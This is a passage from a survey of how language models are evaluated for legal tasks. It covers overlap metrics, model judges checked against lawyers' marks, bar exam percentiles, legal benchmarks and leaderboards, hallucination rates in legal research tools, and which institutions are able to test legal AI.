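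This last recommendation is most concrete when applied to fairness. Most of the 140 papers mentioned ethical concerns only in general terms. One exception was a study by Malic and colleagues, who hid a racial term in the text of criminal cases and had a model guess whether it was "black" or "white". They considered the model racially blind if it could do no better than chance. The test makes some sense for American courts but little for Indian ones, where caste may matter more.

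For India, Tripathi and colleagues devised the Legal Safety Score. It is a weighted harmonic mean of a model's F1 and a fairness score, which measures how consistently the model answers when a person's caste, religion or gender changes. The formula penalises imbalance between the two. With equal weights, a hypothetical model with an F1 of 0.90 and a fairness score of 0.50 would get 0.64, while one with 0.75 on both would get 0.75. Including F1 is sensible because a model that gave everyone the same wrong answer would be perfectly consistent.

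The Legal Safety Score shows that a context-sensitive metric can include a general one. It also shows that a formula has limits, because some Indian family law depends on a person's religion, and giving everyone the same answer would sometimes be a legal error. Kelsall and colleagues accept that mathematics cannot settle what is fair, and they advise users to keep doubting a system's recommendations even if the system has a good fairness score.

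The team praises Iqbal (2023) for choosing a model that met a law firm's privacy requirements, and suggests that testing GPT-style models may be of little use to many legal organisations because such models don't meet those requirements. Institutions in the UK justice system, at least, have since adopted them. Sargeant found 45 AI tools in use or in development there in 2026. The kind of model was disclosed for 13 of them, and 11 of those ran on proprietary general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT family. Contracts for business customers may have dealt with the privacy concerns. The team's advice rests on the principle that researchers should test the models people will really use, which is now a reason to test GPT-style models.

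The recommendations come with no order of priority or estimate of the work involved. A doctoral student could add an "unclear" label in an afternoon, but a trial inside a law firm might take a year to arrange. Researchers may reasonably start with the quickest changes, which will mostly be to the test rather than the setting.

### What later surveys found

No one has repeated the count for papers published after February 2025. Three surveys from 2026 cover related topics using different methods, and two of them describe much the same pattern.

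Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, examined the benchmarks themselves. Eight of the 11 multi-task legal benchmarks in their overview used some form of F1, and five used ROUGE. They found that test makers had drawn mainly on legal exams, descriptions of case facts and expert annotations, which are tidier than the redundant and ambiguous material in real cases. One of their examples is LexEval, a Chinese benchmark of 14,150 questions. Its privacy questions test whether a model knows privacy law, but not whether it would protect a client's private information in a conversation, which a law firm would need to know.

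Hu and colleagues conclude that evaluation should rely mainly on written answers, supplemented by labels, and that legal experts should write detailed marking criteria. The British team recommended something similar. However, the 11 benchmarks date from 2021 to 2024, so the survey confirms the earlier pattern but provides little evidence of whether it has continued.

The survey by Sun and colleagues is more up to date. It maps 327 technical studies from 2022 to 2025, and its discussion extends to July 2026. Most of the studies came from a search of preprints, which Scopus would largely have missed. Sun and colleagues report that studies of judgement prediction often measure accuracy or F-scores on a closed set of labels, and that most benchmarks leave out users, interfaces and responsibilities. They warn that their sample cannot show how common a practice is, and a single reviewer did the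 screening, so their agreement with the review is informed opinion rather than a second count.

They also consider whether a source has legal force in the case at hand, a kind of context that the British review hardly discusses. A model may accurately quote a statute that supports its answer, yet the statute may have been repealed or belong to another country. Sun and colleagues want tests to check separately whether a source is relevant, whether it supports the claim and whether it has legal force. A program could do some of this checking automatically with a dated collection of statutes. Ordinary benchmarks can therefore test part of what makes legal work dependent on context, provided that they specify a place and a date.

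Newer benchmarks have moved away from labels. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), the early legal benchmarks compared answers with a fixed key, and evaluators turned to expert assessment as the field took up open-ended legal documents. *PLawBench* (2026) criticises older tests for separating tasks that depend on each other, such as finding the relevant statute and predicting the judgement, and offers three realistic tasks with marking criteria written by experts. *LexRubric* (2026) has 649 open-ended Chinese legal tasks and 12,337 criteria, an average of 19 per task. The claim that researchers reduce legal work to classification fits these benchmarks much less well than it fits the studies of 2023 and 2024.

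The older format is still in use. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) presents a test of 1,042 questions: 305 multiple choice, 682 semi-open and only 55 (about 5%) fully open. Contributors wrote questions in the areas of law they knew best. Kelsall and colleagues hoped that involving experts would broaden the tasks, but it evidently does not guarantee open-ended ones.

Benchmarks that grade written answers against expert criteria also leave out the user. *LexRubric* states that it does not test the deployment of a real legal service. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) argues that legal benchmarks usually give the model facts that an expert has already selected and arranged, so the score is an upper bound on how well it would do for someone without a lawyer. Such a person may bury the decisive fact in a long story, leave it out, or start from a mistaken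 idea of the law, so even a test with excellent marking criteria can overestimate how much help the public would get.

Some researchers have begun to combine methods. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) describes a study that draws on benchmarking but also has subject experts review sampled chatbot transcripts, because benchmarks can approximate real use poorly. The British team asked for this mixture of numbers and judgement, but one study is not enough evidence that it has become common.

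Of the 48 UK studies in Sargeant's review, 16 evaluated a tool in a real or pilot setting and 15 were technical benchmarks. This mix differs from that of the 140 papers, in good part because Sargeant was looking for real-world evidence and searched government and commissioned reports as well as journals. The review also includes 109 international studies, chosen to fill gaps in the British evidence, of which 61 were benchmarks. That set is not representative, but it suggests that benchmarks are easier to find than trials, even for someone looking for trials.

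The 16 real-world evaluations do not show that context-sensitive evaluation is established. Several covered a single organisation, and the tool's developer or sponsor carried out some of them. Sargeant found that evaluations relied on how much time staff believed they had saved and how satisfied they were with the outputs, and examined the people using a tool rather than those with the legal problem. None of the 48 studies followed what happened to people whose cases were sorted, advised on or decided with the help of AI.

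## Tests of the metrics against lawyers' judgement

Kelsall and colleagues counted the metrics that legal researchers use, but a count can't show whether the metrics' scores match lawyers' judgements. Other researchers have tested this by asking people to mark outputs that a program had also scored.

An invented example shows how far a metric's score can differ from a lawyer's judgement. Suppose the reference text is "The court dismisses the claim because the limitation period has expired". The limitation period is the time the law allows for bringing a claim. One model writes "The claim fails as it was filed too late". Another writes "The court allows the claim because the limitation period has not expired".

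A lawyer would accept the first answer and reject the second, which reverses the result. ROUGE-1 recall, the simplest overlap metric, is the share of the reference's words that reappear in the output. The first answer shares 2 of the 11 words ("the" and "claim") and scores 0.18, while the second shares 10 and scores 0.91. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of adjacent words, also scores the second answer higher, because it shares 7 of the 10 pairs and the first shares only 1.

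The example shows only that overlap metrics can fail. They would still be useful if wrong answers usually shared fewer words with the reference than right answers did. Testing this requires people to mark real outputs.

### Rulings, facts and a metric made for law

Ammar, Koubaa and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of Arabic Legal Rulings using Large Language Models*, ran such a test on Saudi commercial cases. They collected 10,813 cases from a government website and set 100 aside for testing. Models read the description of each case and wrote the ruling. The team tested 14 versions of three models, varying the language, input length and training. Each version received BLEU and ROUGE scores, and marks out of 5 from GPT-3.5 and from one person with a background in Arabic legal decisions. This person ignored differences in wording and gave partial credit when a ruling was right but the sum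 of money was wrong.

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, 0 means no such pattern, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises. ROUGE-1 precision, the share of an output's words found in the reference, had a correlation of −0.79 with the human marks for the versions that worked in English translation. The marks from GPT-3.5 correlated better with the human marks, at 0.92 in Arabic and 0.60 in English. But GPT-3.5 gave 2 out of 5 to a string of meaningless words and symbols, and 4 out of 5 to an output that only repeated its instructions and part of the case.

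These figures are fragile because the correlations appear to compare the versions' average scores, and only eight versions worked in Arabic and six in English. Ammar and colleagues attribute the low overlap scores partly to their own preparation of the text. They did not reduce Arabic words to their stems, so the same word with a different ending counted as a mismatch. *BALSAM* (2025), a platform for testing models on Arabic tasks in general, also found that BLEU and ROUGE had a low average correlation with human judgement. Some of the problems in the Saudi study may therefore come from the Arabic language rather than the legal subject matter.

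Short factual answers raise a milder form of the problem. El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain*, asked eight small models 8,920 questions about laws and cases, such as who wrote the majority opinion in a given case. They scored the answers under three rules. Exact matching accepts only the stored name, alias matching also accepts alternative names, and fuzzy matching accepts any answer that contains one of these names. SaulLM, a model with extra training on legal texts, had a measured precision of 35.6% under exact matching, 73.2% under alias matching and 81.2% under fuzzy matching. Mistral-7B rose from last place to third as the matching became looser.

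But looser marking accepts some wrong answers. The correct jurisdiction for the case *Rummel v. Estelle* is "United States", so "the state of Louisiana, United States" is wrong even though it contains the right answer. El Hamdani and colleagues inspected such cases by hand and added rules to catch them. They did not have lawyers mark the answers, so the study can't show which marking rule comes closest to a lawyer's view. Precision also ignores the questions that a model declines to answer. SaulLM declined about 40% of the questions and answered 48.9% of the full set correctly, while Mistral-7B answered 59.4% correctly.

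Liu and colleagues introduced the Legal Text Score in *Low-Resource Court Judgment Summarization for Common Law Systems* (2024). It uses language models with extra training on court judgments to estimate how probable the summary's wording is, given the reference, and how probable the reference is, given the summary. A paraphrase can score well because the metric does not count shared words. Ordinary words have a weight of 1, while words in important legal phrases have a weight of 1 + e^w, where w rises from 0 to 1 with the importance of the phrase. A legal term therefore counts between 2 and about 3.7 times as much as an ordinary word.

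In the invented case, the extra weight would go to phrases such as "limitation period", which the wrong answer reproduces. The word "not", which reverses the meaning, would keep its ordinary weight because it is hardly a legal term, although the probabilities might still reflect the reversal.

Liu and colleagues had three annotators compare summaries from different models, but they correlated their new Legal Text Score with ROUGE and another automatic metric, not with the annotators' choices. Kelsall and colleagues cite the study as evidence that overlap metrics have proved unreliable in law. The correlations can't support that claim or show whether the Legal Text Score is any closer to lawyers' judgement.

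### Summaries of court cases

ROUGE should work best on summaries, since its designers intended it for evaluating them. Few of the 140 papers in the British review used ROUGE, but according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025), about 95% of papers that present methods for summarising legal texts use it.

The evidence that metrics such as ROUGE work for legal summaries is mixed. For *Legal Case Document Summarization* (2022), three experts marked 35 summaries of Indian cases, produced by seven methods. Methods trained on example summaries had better ROUGE scores, but the experts' marks did not follow that pattern. *An Evaluation Framework for Legal Document Summarization* (2022) tested ROUGE-L, which scores a summary on the words it shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. ROUGE-L's correlation with human scores was 0.18 for Indian documents and −0.21 for Australian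 ones. The paper's own metric had the highest average correlation across the two sets, at only 0.15.

*A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* (2024) found much higher correlations for two kinds of ROUGE, between 0.6 and 0.8, but they were not statistically significant. In *Unlocking Legal Knowledge* (2024), a study of Swiss court decisions, ROUGE-L and a language model acting as the marker each had a correlation of 0.26 with legal experts' marks.

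ROUGE may work on some legal summaries, but because the results range from −0.21 to 0.8, a researcher can't assume it works on a new set of documents without checking. That check needs more than the few dozen summaries that some of these studies used.

### Language models as markers

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly replaced overlap metrics with model judges, which are language models that mark the output of other models. The judge usually receives a rubric that lists criteria and the points for each, and often a correct answer to compare against. It can recognise a paraphrase and costs far less than a lawyer.

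A Polish experiment shows how badly a language model can mark legal writing. The National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts in Poland, and lawyers who want to join it must draft a judgment in a written exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models draft judgments for the exam, and the official examining committee marked them. GPT-4o then marked the same judgments, using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. The table gives the committee's marks first and GPT-4o's second.

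| Author of the judgment | Use of legal provisions (out of 30) | Analysis of facts (out of 30) | Total (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 5 / 27 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 8 / 27 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 / 28 | 4 / 25 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o would have passed three candidates that the committee failed. The two gave nearly the same marks for language and style but differed on the law. The committee found citations of provisions that do not exist and of others that were irrelevant. Its members admitted that the judgments had looked convincing at first glance, which may explain GPT-4o's higher marks. The experiment covered only one case, three scripts and one AI judge, a model from 2024.

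The German study *BenGER* (2026), by Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, is larger and uses newer models. Its exam answers follow a fixed pattern in which the writer names the legal rule, defines its terms, applies them to the facts and draws a conclusion. The team selected 45 answers to 15 cases. People wrote a third of the answers unaided and a third with AI help, and language models wrote the rest. Three reviewers marked each answer blind, using the same 100-point rubric as the judge model, GPT-5.4-mini.

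The judge's marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average. They were typically 10.8 points away from that average, but were above it about as often as below it, and by about as much. The reviewers differed more among themselves, with an average gap of 23.9 points between the highest and lowest marks for the same answer.

Nagl and colleagues then applied a stricter test of whether the judge could replace a human reviewer. On answers written by people, with or without AI help, the judge matched or beat three of the five reviewers. Because there were only five reviewers, the 95% confidence interval for that share is wide, from 0.15 to 0.95. On answers written by models, the judge matched none of the reviewers, and the other five judges the team tried also did worse on such answers. This is a serious weakness because benchmarks use judges to mark model-written answers.

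The same study offers the best evidence in favour of overlap metrics. METEOR, which can also give credit for related word forms, had a correlation of about 0.72 with the human marks, almost as high as the judge's. Nagl and colleagues attribute this to good answers citing the same statutes and going through the same steps in similar words. Overlap metrics may therefore work well where lawyers write to a template, and much less well for a letter of advice.

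Other studies are more favourable to model judges. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) argues that its judge for legal questions comes closer to lawyers' scores than BLEU, ROUGE and several other metrics do. For *SAHM* (2026), two experts and a model judge used the same 10-point rubric to mark 200 Arabic answers, including some on Islamic finance and religious rulings, and their scores agreed closely.

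A judge can correlate well with lawyers' marks and still be far too lenient, however. In the Polish experiment, the correlation between the committee's three totals and GPT-4o's works out at 0.80, higher than the German judge's 0.76. Three scripts are far too few to give that number any weight, but they illustrate that correlation does not measure leniency. A judge that added 50 points to every mark the lawyers gave would correlate perfectly with them and pass everyone. A validation study should also report the average difference between the marks and how often the pass or fail decisions match, as the German team did.

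### When lawyers disagree with each other

Lawyers may disagree about the right answer, though the tests so far have used their marks as the standard. *Conceptual Questions in Developing Expert-Annotated Data* (Ma, Waldon and Nyarko, 2023) describes a small pilot study in which mid-level to senior lawyers judged whether custom-written contracts were coherent and marked clauses that conflicted with each other. According to Kelsall and colleagues' summary, the lawyers identified 43 conflicts, but only two participants made similar annotations.

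If one of these lawyers had written the answer key, most of the others would have failed the test. Kelsall and colleagues conclude that comparing a model's output with a single ground truth is unreliable, and they recommend using several evaluators. The pilot study supports this recommendation because it shows that one expert's opinion is as doubtful as one answer key. The Saudi study relied on one expert's opinion, and Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that several people should have marked the rulings.

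The lawyers may disagree less than it appears, because some might have missed conflicts in a long contract that they would accept if a colleague pointed them out. Showing each participant the others' findings would separate oversights from differences of interpretation. Custom-written contracts are also hard to assess, and lawyers would surely agree more often on simpler questions, such as whether a document has a signature.

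German examiners disagree widely about the same answer. Nagl and colleagues cite a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams on a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is the pass mark in German state exams. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average.

Disagreement among the markers also limits how closely any automatic score can match their marks. The pooled marks in the German study had a reliability of 0.84, where 1 means perfectly repeatable. By a standard formula, even a perfect marker's scores would have a correlation of only about √0.84, or 0.92, with those marks. If the pool is an average of three reviewers, a single reviewer's reliability is about 0.64 and the maximum correlation falls to 0.80. A correlation of 0.76 with one lawyer's marks could therefore be nearly as high as possible, while the same correlation with an average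 of three leaves clear room for improvement.

Legal datasets rarely let readers make such a calculation. Braun analysed the annotation of legal datasets and found that none of them kept any trace of disagreement between annotators. Users see one label per item and can't tell a unanimous answer from a narrow majority.

### What better marking costs

The most direct remedy is to use several raters. This takes a lot of experts' time, so researchers tend to use small samples. The German team needed 180 reviews for its 45 answers, including one by the author of each task. For *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), one experienced attorney ranked summaries of 25 court rulings, but two other experts ranked summaries of only five to check the attorney's judgement. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026), a report on a Chinese legal model, used 2,490 cases to test how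 well the model predicted judgments, which a program could score, but only 50 to test its summaries, which people had to mark. If a model does well on 80% of the items, the 95% margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points with 2,490 items and 11 with 50.

Raters can also discuss their differences. In *Annotators-in-the-loop* (2023), a study of Italian case law, annotators recorded how certain they were and then negotiated. Discussion can correct oversights, but it takes even more time, and the agreed label hides any real disagreement unless the researchers also publish the original answers.

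Once two people have marked the same items, measuring their agreement costs almost nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two raters agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two lawyers each read 100 clauses and flag 10 as unlawful, but only 5 of the flagged clauses are the same. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, so pₒ is 0.90. Each lawyer flags 10% of the clauses, so pₑ is 0.1² + 0.9², or 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.90.

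In the German study, kappa was 0.60 for agreement between the judge and the reviewers on whether an answer should pass or fail. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was between 0.60 and 0.68 for the annotators in Liu and colleagues' study. Both statistics measure agreement rather than correctness, so two lawyers who both rely on a repealed statute can have a kappa of 1.

Rubrics make raters look for the same things, but someone has to write them, and a rubric for German exams is of little use for an English contract. Raters who follow a rubric may also penalise a sound argument that its writers did not foresee. In the German study, the judge and the reviewers disagreed more when an answer reached its result by a different route from the reference solution. Having a rubric does not guarantee accurate marking either. In the Polish experiment, GPT-4o had the official criteria and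 still gave 28 points out of 30 for provisions that the committee thought worth nothing.

Kelsall and colleagues also suggest reference-free scoring, which needs no model answer. A program or a person might assess a text's coherence or check its facts against the case file. This avoids penalising an answer for differing from one lawyer's version. But a coherent text can be wrong about the law, and these scores need checking against experts too. *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* tested SummaC, a measure of factual consistency, on legal summaries and found that its scores correlated very weakly or not significantly with human judgement.

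Researchers can sometimes avoid disputes over the right answer by creating the faults themselves. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) used language models to insert contradictions into existing contracts, so the researchers knew what a system ought to find. This is much cheaper than paying lawyers to search. It is also less realistic, because models also checked the inserted faults, and a contradiction that a model invents may be easier to spot than those that Ma and colleagues' lawyers disagreed about.

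## Exams, leaderboards and sample legal work

Most published evidence about the legal ability of language models comes from tests without real users. Some tests use exam questions, and others use assignments like those law firms give junior lawyers. Tests that are closer to legal practice cost more to write and mark, so fewer organisations can afford to run them.

### The bar exam

American law graduates usually have to pass a bar exam before they can practise. The Uniform Bar Exam, which most states use, is scored out of 400, with half the points for multiple-choice questions and half for essays and practical tasks, such as writing a memo from a supplied file. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) put GPT-4's score at about 297, above the pass mark in every state that used the exam. OpenAI placed the model at about the 90th percentile of candidates, which led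 to headlines like the one in Forbes.

A percentile depends on who else sat the exam. Martínez (2024) found in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* that the 90th percentile reported for GPT-4 matched figures for February sittings in Illinois. Many February candidates have already failed in July, and they score lower than candidates in general. The same score ranked much lower against other groups.

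| Comparison group | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, written part |
|---|---|---|
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The last row matters most to a law firm, which can only hire people who passed. Martínez also questioned the marks for the written part, which did not come from official bar examiners.

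In *Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence for Legal Applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) objected to using the exam itself as evidence, since a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions. A bar exam works reasonably well for people because those who have learned that much law can usually also read a letter and notice a deadline. Nobody had shown that this was true of a model. The objection is weaker for the exam's practical tasks, which are small samples of legal work, but these carry only a fifth of the points. The dispute is now mostly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is long out of date and test makers have moved on to other formats.

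### LegalBench

A team led by Neel Guha, then at Stanford, released LegalBench in 2023. The benchmark divides legal reasoning into 162 short tasks, which 40 contributors wrote or adapted from existing datasets. The tasks therefore reflect the data the contributors had and the skills they thought worth testing.

LegalBench covers four types of task besides recalling a rule and working out the outcome under a supplied rule. In issue spotting, a model might decide whether a layperson's online post raises a housing problem. In rule application, it explains how a rule applies to a set of facts. Interpretation includes sorting contract clauses by their effect. Rhetorical understanding includes recognising when a judge has relied on a dictionary to interpret a statute. Most answers are a label or a few words, so a program can mark them and testing another model costs little.

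Vals AI, a company that specialises in testing AI for professional work, runs a *LegalBench* leaderboard of 149 models. On 1 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 88.56%, just ahead of its successor, Claude Fable 5.1. The top 27 models were within four percentage points of one another. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 86.02% and ranked above the newer GPT-5.1.

LegalBench no longer separates the leading models well because their scores have bunched together. The remaining questions may be hard, or some of the stored answers may be wrong, as FutureHouse reported for Humanity's Last Exam, but total scores alone don't show why. The benchmark can still help a firm that wants the kind of work it tests, such as sorting thousands of clauses. Gemini 3 Flash scored 86.86% and costs a twentieth as much as Claude Fable 5 for the same amount of input text, so the firm might reasonably start with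 the cheaper model.

### Questions from people with legal problems

Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* is closer to a lawyer's daily work. Experts wrote its 262 questions about US immigration law for seven kinds of people who might ask them, such as an employer or a university adviser. They also wrote the rubrics for marking the answers. On 28 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first of the 25 models, with a score of 75.44%.

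That figure is the average share of rubric items that the model's answers met. Only 26.3% of its answers met every item. This second figure is much lower because missing a single item is enough to exclude an answer. If a model had an independent 75.4% chance of meeting each item, it would meet every item on a five-item rubric about 24% of the time and on a ten-item rubric about 6% of the time. The average may matter more to a lawyer who checks every answer, but someone who acts on an answer without checking it needs it to be complete.

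The breakdown by topic is more useful than the ranking. The models met 64.0% of the items about established law but only 7.3% of those about rules from 2025 and 2026. Even with web search, the best model met 43.1% of the recent items. Even the best model did worse on questions from the most vulnerable people, scoring 63.9%. This group includes immigrants whose protection from deportation is temporary and depends on current government policy. Every model explained the general rules better than it applied them to the person asking.

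Vals AI concludes that no model performs well enough to be trusted with immigration guidance. That is reasonable advice for someone who can afford a lawyer, but someone who can't may have to rely on a friend or an online forum, and the scores don't show whether a model would be better or worse. Vals AI also reports that the 25 models together met about 93% of the items. A careful user who consulted all of them would not necessarily get a 93% answer, because the user would have to know which model was right on each point.

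Models earn credit on Immigration Bench for asking about missing facts, but those that asked more questions did not give better legal guidance. The company Scale AI and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singaporean government body, developed a benchmark that concentrates on the skill of noticing what is missing. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes its 1,860 scenarios, which test legal reasoning and whether a model recognises ambiguity. A good score would be encouraging, but the immigration results suggest that a model can ask the right question and then use the answer poorly.

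Vals AI also worked with NextLadder Ventures to test 23 models on civil legal needs. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) describes the method. Legal-aid experts helped develop 504 scenarios involving the law of six states. The published evaluation used 252 of them, and the testers kept the rest for private checks. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and the model being tested could ask questions and search the web. An automated judge then marked the conversation against the experts' rubrics.

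The models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining legal concepts, but only 30% to 50% of those for naming a specific service, such as a local legal-aid office. Twenty-one models included a national directory in at least 70% of their final answers. A directory is accurate, but the person may still have to work out which office covers their area. An accuracy test on legal questions would not have revealed this weakness.

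Qwen 3.8 Max had the highest overall score, 76.37%, though its lead over the next two models was within the margin of error. No model reached 80%, the standard Vals AI had set for a dependable first contact. That standard is a judgement about what people need, so it would be easier to interpret if readers could compare it with how a court's self-help staff score on the same scenarios.

In the simulated conversations, the tested model has to draw out some of the facts itself, which partly addresses Lou and Shin's objection that legal benchmarks give models facts an expert has already arranged. But GPT-5 playing a frightened tenant may still describe the problem more clearly than a real tenant would.

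### Long assignments

Lawyers in firms spend much of their time on documents that depend on many others. In May 2026, Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, released the Legal Agent Benchmark to test such work. It has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas and about 75,000 criteria, according to *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026). A model passes a task only if its work meets every criterion for that task. The leading models at the time passed fewer than 10% of the tasks.

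Progress since then has been fast. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that when Vals AI ran the benchmark in October, the best model passed about a quarter of the tasks. The size of the gain is approximate because the two runs may have differed in more than the models.

The pass rates may make the work look worse than it is, because a model must meet every criterion to pass a task, and tasks average about 62 criteria. If the criteria were independent, a model would need to meet nearly 98% of them to pass a quarter of the tasks, and meeting 99% would give a pass rate of only about 54%. Real mistakes tend to cluster, because misreading one clause can cause a model to miss several criteria, so a model could pass a quarter of the tasks while meeting less than 98% of the criteria. A partner who reviews every draft could get a lot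 of use from work that misses one criterion, but a client who sends the document straight to the other side could not rely on it, particularly without knowing which criterion the model had missed.

In *Motivations for Reframing Large Language Model Benchmarking for Legal Applications*, Ranjan and Ma criticized the points system of BigLaw Bench, an earlier Harvey benchmark. The points appeared arbitrary to them, and style and structure counted for much less than individual facts. They also could not tell whether lawyers or researchers had done the marking. They proposed that senior lawyers compare work by models and by people without knowing which is which, choose the version they prefer and explain why.

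A preference test would capture qualities that a fixed list of criteria leaves out, such as a creative argument. It would also preserve disagreement, which Ranjan and Ma regard as a normal part of legal work, not an error. But they accept that the results might vary too much between lawyers for anyone to reproduce them exactly. Lawyers would also need time to check citations, because the examiners in the Polish exam found the models' judgments convincing until they did so.

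The AI data company micro1 has published three more benchmarks: LegalReasonBench, which tests long chains of legal reasoning; ContractBench, made with the company Ivo; and RedlineBench, made with Crosby. A redline is a contract with proposed changes marked on it. Zhang and colleagues cite results from the first two as evidence that models have substantial limitations in long reasoning and in contract review that depends on context. All three researchers work for micro1, and Yang led the development of the benchmarks. They disclose this and state that the independent public benchmarks alone lead to the same conclusion. Harvey's results are consistent with that conclusion, although Harvey itself sells legal AI.

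### Errors in legal research tools

Many lawyers use products that search a legal database and write an answer from what they find, rather than a language model alone. Vendors promoted these products as a way to avoid hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim with about 200 questions. Some were ordinary research questions, while others contained a false premise or depended on a particular court or date. An answer counted as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. The LexisNexis tool hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and a Thomson Reuters tool on about 33%.

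Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests had found an error rate of about 10%. Guha, Zhang and colleagues suggest in *There is no free benchmark* (*PNAS*, July 2026) that the two tests may have used different kinds of questions, but they can't be sure because only the academic team made its method public. Two of them, Daniel Ho and Christopher Manning, also worked on the academic test, so they are not neutral about it. Still, their explanation is possible. Suppose a tool errs on 50% of tricky questions and 5% of routine ones. If 60% of the test questions are tricky, its error rate is 32%. If 10% are tricky, the rate is 9.5%. Both figures would be correct, but a firm could work out its own rate only if it knew what share of its questions were tricky.

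A vendor can also choose an easy test and give it an impressive name. Guha and colleagues describe a press release in which Paxton AI announced more than 94% accuracy on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The task was to recognise whether one case had explicitly overruled another. Simple programs that look only at which words appear can do this almost perfectly.

Later tests have covered more products but have not settled how often the leading ones err. More than 80 AI legal assistants were on the market by February 2025, according to Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* (2025). That report tested products from Harvey, Thomson Reuters and two other companies on tasks such as summarising documents and extracting information from them, but deferred legal research. The sequel, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, compared Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT with a group of lawyers on 200 research questions.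 The AI products were at least as accurate as the lawyers, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

The four products performed strongly, but none of the market leaders was among them, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out. A lawyer who uses Westlaw therefore learned little about their own tool. If companies can choose whether to take part, the published results will also tend to favour AI, because a company that expects to do badly has good reason to stay away.

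Court records show that mistakes reach judges. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI’s Legibility Problem* (2026) mentions more than 1,700 legal cases involving invented facts, cases or laws. This count can't replace a test. Nobody can calculate an error rate from it without knowing how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, and nobody knows that number. Most of these cases also don't show whether a specialised product would have done better than a general chatbot.

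### Who can afford to test legal AI

Guha and colleagues call a field legible if the public can find benchmark results for the systems that people in it commonly use. They argue that legal AI is not legible, mainly because of the institutions that could do the testing. Legal tests are expensive because trained lawyers have to write and mark them. The necessary data is often confidential. And outsiders would seldom trust the organisations that have money and access.

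They divide benchmark design into six decisions and judge how well placed each kind of institution is to make them. The table summarizes their assessment.

| Decision | Vendors | Law firms and other buyers | Academics | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks to test | weak | weak | weak | strong |
| Which test items to use | weak | strong | weak | weak |
| How to run the test | weak | strong | strong | weak |
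| What to measure | weak | strong | strong | weak |
| Which products to include | weak | weak | weak | strong |
| What to publish | weak | weak | weak | strong |

Vendors have the money and technical staff to evaluate legal AI tools, but they are poorly placed to do so because they can favour their own product at every step. They also often can't see how clients use it, since the work is confidential. Law firms know the work, but a firm that finds the best tool gains an advantage over its competitors by keeping quiet. Universities have technical skill and no product to sell, but they lack money and access to many products. Their researchers also have less reason to keep a test up to date, since they can publish the first test of a new task but not its tenth update.

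Access to the law itself is also difficult in the United States, where a few companies control the comprehensive collections. Vals AI's *CaseLaw v2* describes strict licensing and high prices for case law in the US and Canada. These restrictions have one advantage for test makers, because a model is less likely to have seen material that its developer had no right to use in training.

The table reflects Guha and colleagues' judgement, not a measurement, and it is probably too harsh on vendors. Harvey released its benchmark openly, and the leading models did very badly on it. But those were general models, and Harvey sells to lawyers who find general models inadequate, so the poor results did not hurt its business. The paper's claim that no public benchmarks exist for large areas of practical legal work was also out of date when it was published, because Harvey's had appeared two months earlier.

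No column is strong on all six decisions, but law firms and public bodies have opposite strengths, which makes a case for cooperation. Guha and colleagues propose three arrangements for different budgets:

- With ample money and expertise, one independent institution would do everything and repeat the tests regularly. Their model is the US standards institute NIST, which has tested facial recognition systems since 1994. Companies submit their systems, and NIST tests them on private data.
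- With roughly a tenth of those resources, a coordinating body would bring the groups together. Public bodies would choose the tasks, academics would set the procedures, and law firms would contribute money and lawyers. Bar associations could count the work towards lawyers' compulsory training.
- With a tenth of that again, a funder would pay for a few narrow tests. These should concentrate on tools for people without lawyers, such as chatbots that answer questions about bankruptcy, housing or child custody.

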